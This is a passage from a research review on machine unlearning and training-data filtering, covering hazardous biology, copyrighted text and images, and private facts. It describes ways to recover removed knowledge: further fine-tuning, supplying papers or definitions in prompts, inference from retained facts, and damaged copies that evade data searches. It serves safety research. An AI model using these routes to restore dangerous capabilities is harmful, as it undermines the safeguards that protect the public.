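A simple calculation shows why removing a large share of the documents may have little effect. This model is only an illustration. Suppose that each of 200 documents independently has a 5% chance of teaching a model some fact, and that one success is enough. If n documents remain, the chance that the model knows the fact is

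1 − 0.95ⁿ

and the contribution of any one of them, given the others, is 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹.

| Documents remaining | Chance that the model knows the fact | Contribution of one document |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 99.996% | 0.000002 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.0003 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 0.004 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |

Removing half the documents hardly changes the chance, and the developer has to remove 187 of them to bring it below 50%. The individual contributions also do not add up to the effect of the group. Two hundred contributions of 0.000002 total 0.0004, but removing all 200 documents lowers the chance by almost 1. Adding up memorisation scores, or finding that they are all low, is therefore a poor way to judge what a large forget set contributes.

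Real documents are not independent. Extra copies of an article may add little to the first, so 200 documents could have the effect of far fewer. Learning may also build up gradually with repetition, as the experiments with paraphrases suggest. If a model needed about 100 exposures to learn a fact, removing half of 200 documents could determine whether it learned that fact. In Kandpal and colleagues' data, accuracy rises from 25% to above 55% with a thousand times as many relevant documents, a gentler rise than in the toy model. However, they compared different questions, so the curve for one fact could be steeper.

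### What makes unlearning difficult

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, tested how memorisation affects data removal in image classifiers. They compared each unlearned model's accuracy with a retrained model's on the forget set, the retain set and new images. Their overall score multiplies the three results:

(1 − gap on forget set) × (1 − gap on retain set) × (1 − gap on new images)

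Gaps of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points would give a score of 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81, and a perfect match would give 1. For most methods, the score was higher when the model had memorised less of the forget set, as the definition of data removal implies. Running gradient ascent on an unmemorised example may move the model away from the reference.

Zhao and colleagues also found that unlearning was harder when the forget and retain sets were more entangled, meaning the network represented their images similarly. They measured entanglement by dividing the spread within the two sets by the distance between their averages. Methods that train the model to give wrong labels did especially badly. Teaching the model a wrong label for a forgotten image can also change its answer for a retained image that closely resembles it.

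*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) calls this evidence indirect because sets with different degrees of entanglement may also differ in other ways. It proposes changing how the original model is trained while keeping the data and the unlearning method fixed, but notes that this may also change properties of the model other than entanglement.

Zhao and colleagues suggest splitting a forget set into groups of similar examples and unlearning each group separately. This improved their results, but *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) objects that memorisation scores take a lot of computation. The thousands of training runs that Feldman and Zhang used would be infeasible for a large language model.

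The frequency of a fact is easier to estimate if the developer has the training data. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) tests the effect of frequency in a controlled setting by training language models from scratch on invented biographies that appear with different frequencies, then unlearning information from some of them. The more documents state a fact, the easier it should be to remove the influence of one of them, and the harder it should be to remove the knowledge.

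### Copies, quotations and famous people

The contrast between rare text and common knowledge is less clear when a rare item has many copies. If twenty directories copy Susan's number from the original page, each copy may have a low memorisation score even though the number is still private and comes from only one source. The developer has to treat all the copies as one item.

Reviews, essays and collections of quotations often repeat a famous line from a copyrighted novel. If the novel is removed from the training data, the model may still be able to recite that line, but it could lose an obscure paragraph from the same chapter. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in news. Articles from a commentary site that often quoted other outlets had lower memorisation scores, probably because much of their text also appeared elsewhere.

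Thousands of documents may give a famous politician's date of birth, while only one gives her home address. Kandpal and colleagues' results support counting documents for each fact instead of for each person. When a question's subject and its answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. Removing the page with the politician's address might therefore stop the model from knowing it, but would have no noticeable effect on whether the model knows her date of birth.

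## What models still produce when trained without the documents

Several research groups have deleted particular texts, pictures or topics from a dataset and then trained a model from scratch on the rest. Anything these models can still do, they learned from the remaining data, not from deleted material that an unlearning method failed to remove.

### Passages that survive deletion

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can recite a passage after its developer has deleted every copy from the training data. They trained models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters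 did this for 151,598 passages. They deleted those passages from the data and trained a new model on the rest.

Deleting every copy of a passage requires defining a copy. Liu and colleagues used a common definition based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. A passage counts as part of the dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any training text. When n is 50, the full length of the passage, only exact copies count, so a copy with one comma changed stays in the data. When n is 5, the filter also deletes unrelated text that happens to share a five-token phrase. The table gives the results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

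| Length of shared run that leads to deletion | Training data deleted (approximate) | Deleted passages that the retrained model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies only) | 0.05% | 40.1% |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% |

The other models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, completed 40% to 48% of their passages after exact copies were deleted.

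One deleted passage that a model could still produce came from the Sixth Amendment to the United States Constitution. The remaining data contained other quotations of it, including one that left out a few words and one that wrote "state" without a capital letter. Liu and colleagues searched the data for near-copies of a few randomly chosen passages of this kind and found some for each. Under the strictest filter, the passages that models could still produce were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having memorised them, such as the ten times table or an alphabetical index. They found no case of a model composing a deleted passage in a more creative way.

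The 40% is a share of the passages that the original model could recite, and those passages are far from typical. *Train Once, Answer All* set up the same experiment with another model and reports that many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions. If Susan's phone number appeared on only one page, there would be no near-copies from which a model could reconstruct it.

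For verbatim text, the result is partly a warning about careless deletion, since deleting anything that shared ten tokens with a passage removed only 1.6% of the data and prevented all but 2.6% of the completions. It also matters to anyone checking a deletion from outside. A publisher who prompts a model with half a paragraph and gets the other half back may conclude that the developer kept the book, even if the model learned the paragraph from quotations elsewhere. A perfect unlearning method would also leave the model able to complete that paragraph.

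A dishonest developer could exploit the same definition. Liu and colleagues chose recent texts that the models could not plausibly have been trained on, including a social-media post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce the post word for word. A search of the training data for long runs of tokens shared with the post would have found nothing. Larger models could generally reconstruct texts from worse copies.

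### Characters in openly licensed photographs

The same problem arises with images, and n-grams can't be used to find them. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes CommonCanvas, a family of image generators. To avoid copyright disputes, its developers used only about 70 million images with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work under certain conditions. Most of these images had no suitable captions, so the developers used another model to write them. In human evaluations, the largest CommonCanvas model did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2, although its dataset was less than 3% of the size of LAION, the web collection used for comparison.

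*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that one of the models, CommonCanvas-XL-C, still generates recognisable pictures of Mickey Mouse, Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Iron Man. The prompt for one picture was only "Spider Man". The paper describes the training data as free of copyrighted imagery of these characters, but it also shows images of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse from that dataset.

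The most likely explanation is that people photographed costumes, toys and theme-park figures and released the photographs under an open licence. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* anticipated this with its example of Halloween costumes. A photographer can license a photograph without owning any rights to the character it shows. However, *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* does not trace the generated pictures to particular photographs. The captions may also have contributed, because the model that wrote them could have learned the characters' names from other data. The paper shows only a few examples of each character, which establish that the model can draw Mickey Mouse but not how often it does.

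Developers who try to exclude such material can miss some of it. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an image model meant to be trained only on photographs that contained no art. Its developers removed images with art-related words in their captions, then used an image-recognition model to find others. In samples of 10,000 images that they checked by hand, 315 contained artwork such as tapestries, logos and sculptures before filtering, and 72 did afterwards. At that rate, a million photographs would still include about 7,200 with some artwork. This may not matter much for one painter's style, since few of the 7,200 would show that painter's work, but 7,200 photographs of Mickey Mouse would probably be enough for a model to learn to draw him.

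### Filtering hazardous biology

Nobody can list every document that supports a hazardous skill, but a developer can delete far more than the obvious ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology related to biological weapons. They started with 24,453 research papers on fairly harmless subjects close to the dangerous ones. They then used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 of these papers, which produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

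Their strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of the blocklisted terms. It removed about 35 million of the 410 million documents (8.4%) in the main stage of pretraining, and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage that used more scientific text. The weaker filter used the same blocklist in the main stage. In the final stage, it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which removed about 5% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

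O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on each filtered dataset and another on the unfiltered data. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models did not have less text to learn from. The filtered models are the closest approximation so far to a retrained reference for knowledge removal, to the extent that the filter found the full support set.

To test hazardous knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the full set, so they left out the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model had to judge the probability of each answer without seeing the others. All scores below are percentages, and random guessing would score 25% on the first three tests.

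| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, options not shown | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |

Without answer options, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With them, they kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. They may have learned some of the biology from documents that the filter missed, or they may have been good at eliminating implausible answers. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the one with the weaker filter on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, both gained about two points and the gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity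 with multiple-choice tests does not explain the drop.

### Further training and text in the prompt

A low score could also come from suppression, so O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. The two did about equally well in ordinary tests. When the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken model's scores on hazardous knowledge quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores did not change. General encyclopaedia articles are unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken model so much specialised biology so quickly, so it had probably kept the knowledge all along.

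Next, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on all 24,453 hazardous papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack better than the circuit-broken ones, and the researchers report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training as earlier safeguards had.

This is strong evidence of a real gap, but the gap can be filled. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run it could easily run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover relatively harmless material, cost more than $200,000 to make.

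The filtered models could also use the missing information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of the hazardous papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read a scientific abstract and draw an answer from it. Circuit breaking interfered with that ability, so combining the two methods gave better protection. No combination withstood an attacker who trained the model further and also put the abstract in the prompt.

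O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect biology, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with the vocabulary, which helped them pick out plausible answers.

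### Results from other filters

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, obtained a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without those documents, keeping the number of training examples equal. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, they describe this as a 33% reduction:

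(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

Both descriptions are correct, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so it had little knowledge to remove. The study does not give the models' sizes, and it leaves open whether further training or a helpful prompt would bring the knowledge back.

It is hard to tell which documents matter. In a test on artificial documents, Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier was a large language model with written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when they used it to recheck the documents flagged by a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the smaller classifier alone worked better, and they suggest this is because real web pages differed too much from the artificial documents.

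Both studies delete whole documents, so a page about vaccines can be lost because of two paragraphs in it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead. It reports that this gives a better trade-off than document filtering between removing unwanted abilities and keeping the rest, tolerates imperfect labels, and resists attempts to train the abilities back in. According to the DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the paper, the experiments tried to remove medical knowledge. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, the filter caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning that the filtered model did only as well in medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation.

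Even this filter is a "blunt instrument", in the paper's words. Its classifier learns to recognise tokens about the same subject as a dangerous ability, whereas ideally the filter would remove the tokens that improve that ability. It could therefore miss general text that teaches a method, the kind that Ruis and colleagues found most influential for mathematical questions.

### Narrow and broad removal

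These experiments used different tests, so their percentages are not directly comparable. The effect of breadth is clearest in Liu and colleagues' results, where the chance that a model still produced the same kind of passage fell from 40% to 1% as the filter widened. O'Brien and colleagues began with a broad filter, and its effect lasted through further training that undid circuit breaking. In both cases, the result depended on how much related material remained. Deleting the exact text of the Sixth Amendment left many quotations of it, whereas a rule that deleted any page with two specialist terms also removed most of the lectures, reviews and news reports that might have taught the same facts.

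O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. They don't expect it to work for tendencies, such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests, because these require no particular facts. To test this, they examined two models with 1.7 billion parameters that other researchers had trained, one of them without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training on harmful answers, and it was more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of such answers. The models were small and the explanation is still a hypothesis, but the explanation gives a reason not to expect the result for biology to carry over to every request for knowledge removal.

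### What the filters cost

The general scores changed little, and O'Brien and colleagues report no observed harm to unrelated abilities. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the weaker one by 0.1. Because there was only one model for each filter, differences of this size may be due to chance, as may the seven-point gain on LAMBADA. The MMLU score is also an average over 57 subjects, so it can change little even if a few subjects fall sharply. If all subjects counted equally, a 20-point fall in each of the four biological and medical subjects that overlap most with the filter would lower the average by only 1.4 points.

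The blocklist's terms suggest that filtering might also remove legitimate biology and medicine. They include "bioinformatics", "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells), "memory b cells" and "elvitegravir", a drug for HIV. In a test with labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A more selective version, which removed a document only if the classifier gave it more than a 50% probability of being hazardous, deleted 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.4% for the strong filter. Most of the 35 million documents that the strong filter removed were therefore probably legitimate by the classifier's standard.

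O'Brien and colleagues deliberately deleted too much, and they regard more accurate filtering as a solvable engineering problem. This seems right for documents removed by mistake, but it is less convincing for dual-use knowledge, because legitimate users need the same knowledge that the filter is meant to remove. O'Brien's team tested school and college biology separately, but left virology and medical genetics out of that test because those subjects overlap heavily with the hazardous questions. Chen and colleagues found that stricter filtering mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, they saw no significant loss in either subject, but they removed only a third of the measured hazardous knowledge.

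### What small models cannot settle

All the models whose size is known are small by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1, an openly available model of similar size. The researchers stopped adding data once their model passed 50%. A model that would know more without filtering has more knowledge to lose, but it may also learn more from whatever the filter misses.

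Filtering could become more or less effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that it became more effective, perhaps because the unfiltered models were gaining knowledge that the filtered ones could not get. But Liu and colleagues' larger models were better at reconstructing text from damaged copies. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but fail as models become more capable, partly because attackers can supply the missing material in a prompt or through further training. As filtered models grow, they could therefore fall further behind unfiltered ones in what they know unaided and still become more dangerous when used by someone who has the relevant papers.

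The companies that train the largest models have also published little evidence. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several of them had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data. None had given precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

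## Rebuilding removed knowledge by inference and from prompts

A model might still be able to produce a fact even if the developer deleted every training document that states it. The remaining documents may state other facts that imply it, or contain scattered hints that are each too weak to reveal it but that training combines. A user may also put the missing information in the prompt.

### Facts that imply other facts

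*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented family. A model unlearns that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but it retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and that he is Wyatt's father. Anyone who gets these two facts from the model can infer the one it unlearned. The inference is probably right, though Xavier might have had Wyatt with somebody else.

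Wu and colleagues call a removal superficial if it covers only the target fact, and deep if nobody can deduce the target from what remains. Let K be the facts the model knew beforehand, U the facts that unlearning removed, and R a set of rules for deducing one fact from others. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains every fact in K and everything that follows from them through repeated use of the rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact k if

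k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

which means that k does not follow from anything the model still knows.

To see how the removals add up, suppose Wyatt has a sister, Nora, and the model knows five other facts about the family. The facts in any one row of this table are enough to deduce that Camila's child is Wyatt.

| Facts the model still knows | Rule |
|---|---|
| Wyatt's mother is Camila | If B's mother is A, then A's child is B |
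| Camila's husband is Xavier; Wyatt's father is Xavier | If A's husband is B's father, then A's child is B |
| Camila's child is Nora; Wyatt's sister is Nora | If A's child is B's sister, then A's child is B |

Besides the target, the developer has to remove the fact in the first row and at least one fact from each of the other two rows. That makes at least three more facts, and there are four ways to choose three. Now suppose the model also contains the fact that Nora's father is Xavier. Removing "Wyatt's mother is Camila", "Wyatt's father is Xavier" and "Camila's child is Nora" along with the target would no longer be enough. Camila is married to Xavier and Xavier is Nora's father, which together imply that Nora is Camila's child. Because Nora is Wyatt's sister, the target follows again.

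Neither of Triantafillou and colleagues' two targets requires deep unlearning. A model retrained without any sentence that links Camila to Wyatt would still learn who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is. The sentences that teach it those two facts do not express the target, so even the full support set for the target would not obviously include them.

Wu and colleagues built a larger version with 100 invented people, 400 family relationships, 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs, and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters on these facts, then tried to unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Deeply unlearning a single relationship could mean removing more than ten facts. For each attempt, they took a smallest set of facts whose removal would be sufficient for deep unlearning and measured the share of it that the method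 removed, which they called recall. They also measured accuracy, the share of the other facts that the model still knew. None of the four methods they tried reached 0.8 on both measures. Gradient ascent on a Llama 2 model came closest. At settings where its recall was at least 0.8, its accuracy averaged 0.77, meaning the model lost almost a quarter of the other facts.

Even a recall of 0.8 does not meet the definition, because one surviving fact can be enough to restore the target. But the methods received only the target fact, so they could remove the supporting facts only as a side effect. Gradient ascent removed the target alone with little damage.

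Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, also gave the methods the supporting facts. They used relationships between Harry Potter characters. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from two other facts, that Arthur is Ron's father and that he is Ginny's father. For each of 100 such relationships, they searched the model for chains of other facts that support it. They then compared three forget sets: the target facts alone, the targets with every supporting fact the search found, and the targets with a "minimum cut". A minimum cut is the set of facts that breaks every chain when removed and has the lowest total confidence from the model. In the Weasley example, removing either fact about Arthur breaks the chain.

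The table shows the results for gradient ascent on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. All scores range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Facts removed | Supporting chains broken | Nearby facts with unchanged answers | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen | All supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen | Minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
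| Gemma | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma | All supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma | Minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

Removing every supporting fact broke all of Gemma's chains but ruined its reasoning and its knowledge of nearby facts. The minimum cut avoided this damage but left more chains intact. The score for broken chains is an average, so it can be high even when most targets can still be deduced. A target with nineteen of its twenty chains completely broken scores 0.95, but the remaining chain is enough to deduce it. The minimum cut also worked less well with more targets. On the Qwen model, the average score across five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, possibly because the search missed more of the chains for the added targets.

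### A reasoning model as the judge

Real facts rarely follow from one another by strict rules, so in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to judge how well a target fact could be inferred from others. They tested two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on 200 real facts each. After making a model unlearn a fact, they questioned it about related people, places and things. They passed the answers it gave with fairly high confidence to o4-mini, which scored the target fact from 0 (impossible to infer) to 5 (almost certain).

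When the judge could use related facts, the measured effectiveness of unlearning was at least 20% lower in most settings than in a test of the target fact alone, and over 30% lower in more than half. Some of the largest percentages mean little because the method had hardly worked, as with one fall of 74% from 0.027 to 0.007. Where unlearning had worked better, the percentage falls were usually smaller, such as 28% (from 0.715 to 0.516) for one method on the Qwen model.

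Unlearning had removed from one model the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, and o4-mini inferred the removed fact from these two. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a property company may employ many architects. On a sample of 50 facts, o4-mini's scores correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students, which suggests that people would find the same inferences plausible.

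Neither Wei and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested whether the unlearned model draws the inference itself. The tests also relied on information that an ordinary user would lack. Both groups searched for chains connecting the two ends of a fact they already knew, and o4-mini was given the target and only had to rate the support for it. Someone who did not know who designed Brookfield Place would have to work out which questions to ask. The results show that the supporting facts survive unlearning, which is a serious weakness if someone already suspects the answer and wants to confirm it.

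### Patterns that training finds in scattered documents

In the family example, somebody has to combine the facts after training. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Connecting the Dots* whether a model can combine facts during training, so that it has the conclusion afterwards. They call this inductive out-of-context reasoning because the evidence is in the training data, not in the prompt (the model's "context").

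In their best-known task, they gave five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each coded city, giving its distance or direction from known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not copy the name of a neighbour, and the distances contained small random errors. No document said what any coded city was. The model then named the right city 56% of the time, with none of these statements in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. It could also combine the answer with older knowledge. In a multiple-choice question about what people eat in the coded city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong answers, it gave the right food an average probability of 57%.

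A developer who wanted to keep the city secret would have to realise that a list of distances gives it away.

Putting the same evidence in a prompt did not work as well as training on it. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the statements in GPT-3.5's prompt and did not let it reason in writing, it essentially failed to identify the cities. They had chosen the tasks to demonstrate inference in training, so the comparison does not show that training generally works better than prompting.

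Results on their other tasks varied. Models trained on individual coin flips could usually tell a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance, which requires combining information from over a hundred flips. When the training data mixed two unnamed mathematical functions, the models identified the pair at a rate better than chance but still low. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on, and a Llama 3 model gave similar results on the one task the researchers repeated with it.

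The researchers were motivated by the worry that a model might infer a hazardous fact from documents such as descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. They thought 2024 models were unlikely to do this, because it would require far more complex inference than the tasks they tested. A city hidden behind a code name is also unusually easy to infer. Three accurate distances are generally enough to fix a point on a globe, and the model had thousands of statements that all used the same code name. Documents about biology seldom label the missing fact so clearly, and irrelevant text surrounds any evidence they contain. However, the variety of pretraining data might help a model find patterns.

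Later work has found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to choose the risky option could sometimes report that they were risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later examples of behaviour. These results show that models can learn more kinds of things indirectly, but knowledge of a model's own habits is very different from knowledge of a laboratory method.

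### The reversal curse

Models can also miss inferences that look trivial. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in thirty wordings, either all with the name first or all with the description first. They then asked questions in both orders.

| Order in training | Correct when the question kept the order | Correct when it reversed the order |
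|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description that had always followed the name in training, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models and more varied training data did not help.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

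These failures weaken the case for treating everything in a deductive closure as known. GPT-4 often failed to make the kind of inference shown in the first row of the family table, from "Wyatt's mother is Camila" to "Camila's child is Wyatt".

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a model's inability to reverse a statement counts as a failure only if the reversed statement follows from the original. For example, "Dante was born in Florence" does not mean that the person born in Florence is Dante.

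The reversal curse persists in models newer than those in which researchers first described it. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that it remains even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare and may appear in only one order. They reduced it by also training on reversed text. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on facts in one direction still almost never succeeded in the other, but a change to the training data raised the success rate to 50%.

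Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models trained to answer in both directions store a fact as two separate entries, one for each direction, rather than as a single, general version. If so, a developer who removed the fact in one direction might leave the other in place.

The reversal curse largely disappears when the fact is in the prompt, and GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement it had just read. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, could therefore avoid the problem by first recalling the fact in its original order. But it would still have to find the right fact. The name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" gives no clue to Tom Cruise, although a model that listed famous actors and their mothers might eventually reach him. Longer reasoning should help most when the question gives clues about which fact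 to recall.

### Definitions supplied in a prompt

A user who knows what is missing can supply it. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), all at Google DeepMind, argue that this limits what unlearning can do to control a model's uses. They set aside unlearning for privacy. They call the process "ununlearning": a user explains the removed knowledge in a prompt, and the model then behaves as if it had never lost it. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and x a request about the removed subject, ununlearning succeeds when

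M̂(explanation + x) ≈ M(x)

They divide knowledge into axioms, basic facts the model holds, and theorems, which it can derive from them. In their example, the axioms are ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and ask about it. Removing the axioms too would prevent this, but the model could then no longer reason about zebras.

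Shumailov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that has never seen the word "bomb". If a user describes a substance with the relevant properties, a model that can reason and knows enough chemistry may derive a recipe. Better unlearning would not help, since even a model that never trained on the removed material could do this. They conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers for attempts to bring the knowledge back. They expect filters to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

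Removing a concept does not stop a model from using a definition of it, but the tiger example makes the recovery look more complete than it would usually be. A definition restores only the meaning of a word and whatever follows from it. A model told that a tiger is a big striped cat could sort animals correctly, but it would not know where tigers live or how many are left unless the prompt included those facts or the model had learned them under another name.

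The bomb example also assumes a narrow removal that deletes uses of one word but leaves the chemistry. A filter as broad as O'Brien and colleagues' would also remove much of the specialist knowledge the model would need to derive an answer. Their filtered models could still use an abstract placed in the prompt, but in that case the user already had it. The model may explain the abstract or apply it to a new problem, which can be a real help, but it has not recovered the missing facts on its own.

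"UnUnlearning" includes no experiments and acknowledges that descriptions alone are not enough for some tasks. More recent evidence suggests that models do not always make good use of what they read. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that even the best reasoning models it tested could not reliably apply new patterns presented in a prompt. Those patterns were unfamiliar by design, so the result is weaker evidence about definitions built from familiar ideas.

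### From derivable in principle to derived in practice

Almost any textbook knowledge can be derived from something more basic. If a model counted as having all the knowledge that can be derived from what it contains, a developer could remove chemistry only by removing much of physics as well. A safety team needs to know whether a particular user, with a particular model and reasonable effort, would get a usable answer.

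Longer derivations are more likely to fail because errors accumulate. Suppose a derivation takes ten steps, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 98.6% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 67.9% |
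| 50% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A modest improvement at each step can turn a derivation that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds, so a model's failures today are weak evidence that its successors will fail. Repeated attempts also help a great deal, but only if the user can recognise the correct one. A mathematician can check a proof on paper, but someone with ten different laboratory procedures may have to try them, which takes time, materials and skill. The attempts also may not be independent, since a model that lacks a necessary fact can get the same step wrong every time.

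A model cannot infer some facts, such as Susan's phone number, if the remaining data contain no trace of them. Practical work depends on many facts that people found by trial and error. A cook who understands eggs and heat can explain why a soufflé rises, but still has to learn how long one takes in a particular oven. If a hazardous task depends on such details and only a few documents record them, removing those documents could leave a gap that neither the model nor a user with a good definition can fill. A capable model might still narrow down what to try. Determining how often hazardous tasks depend on such details requires empirical evidence, not just the argument about axioms and theorems.

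Wei and colleagues give a definition that allows for these differences. They count a fact e as unlearned if

f(G, e) ≤ γ

where G is everything the unlearned model still knows, f is how well a given adversary can infer e from it, and γ is the level of risk the developer will accept. The result depends on who is doing the inferring. A removal that passed with o4-mini as the adversary could fail with a stronger reasoning model, even though the unlearned model had not changed.

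## Choosing documents and tests to stand for hazardous knowledge

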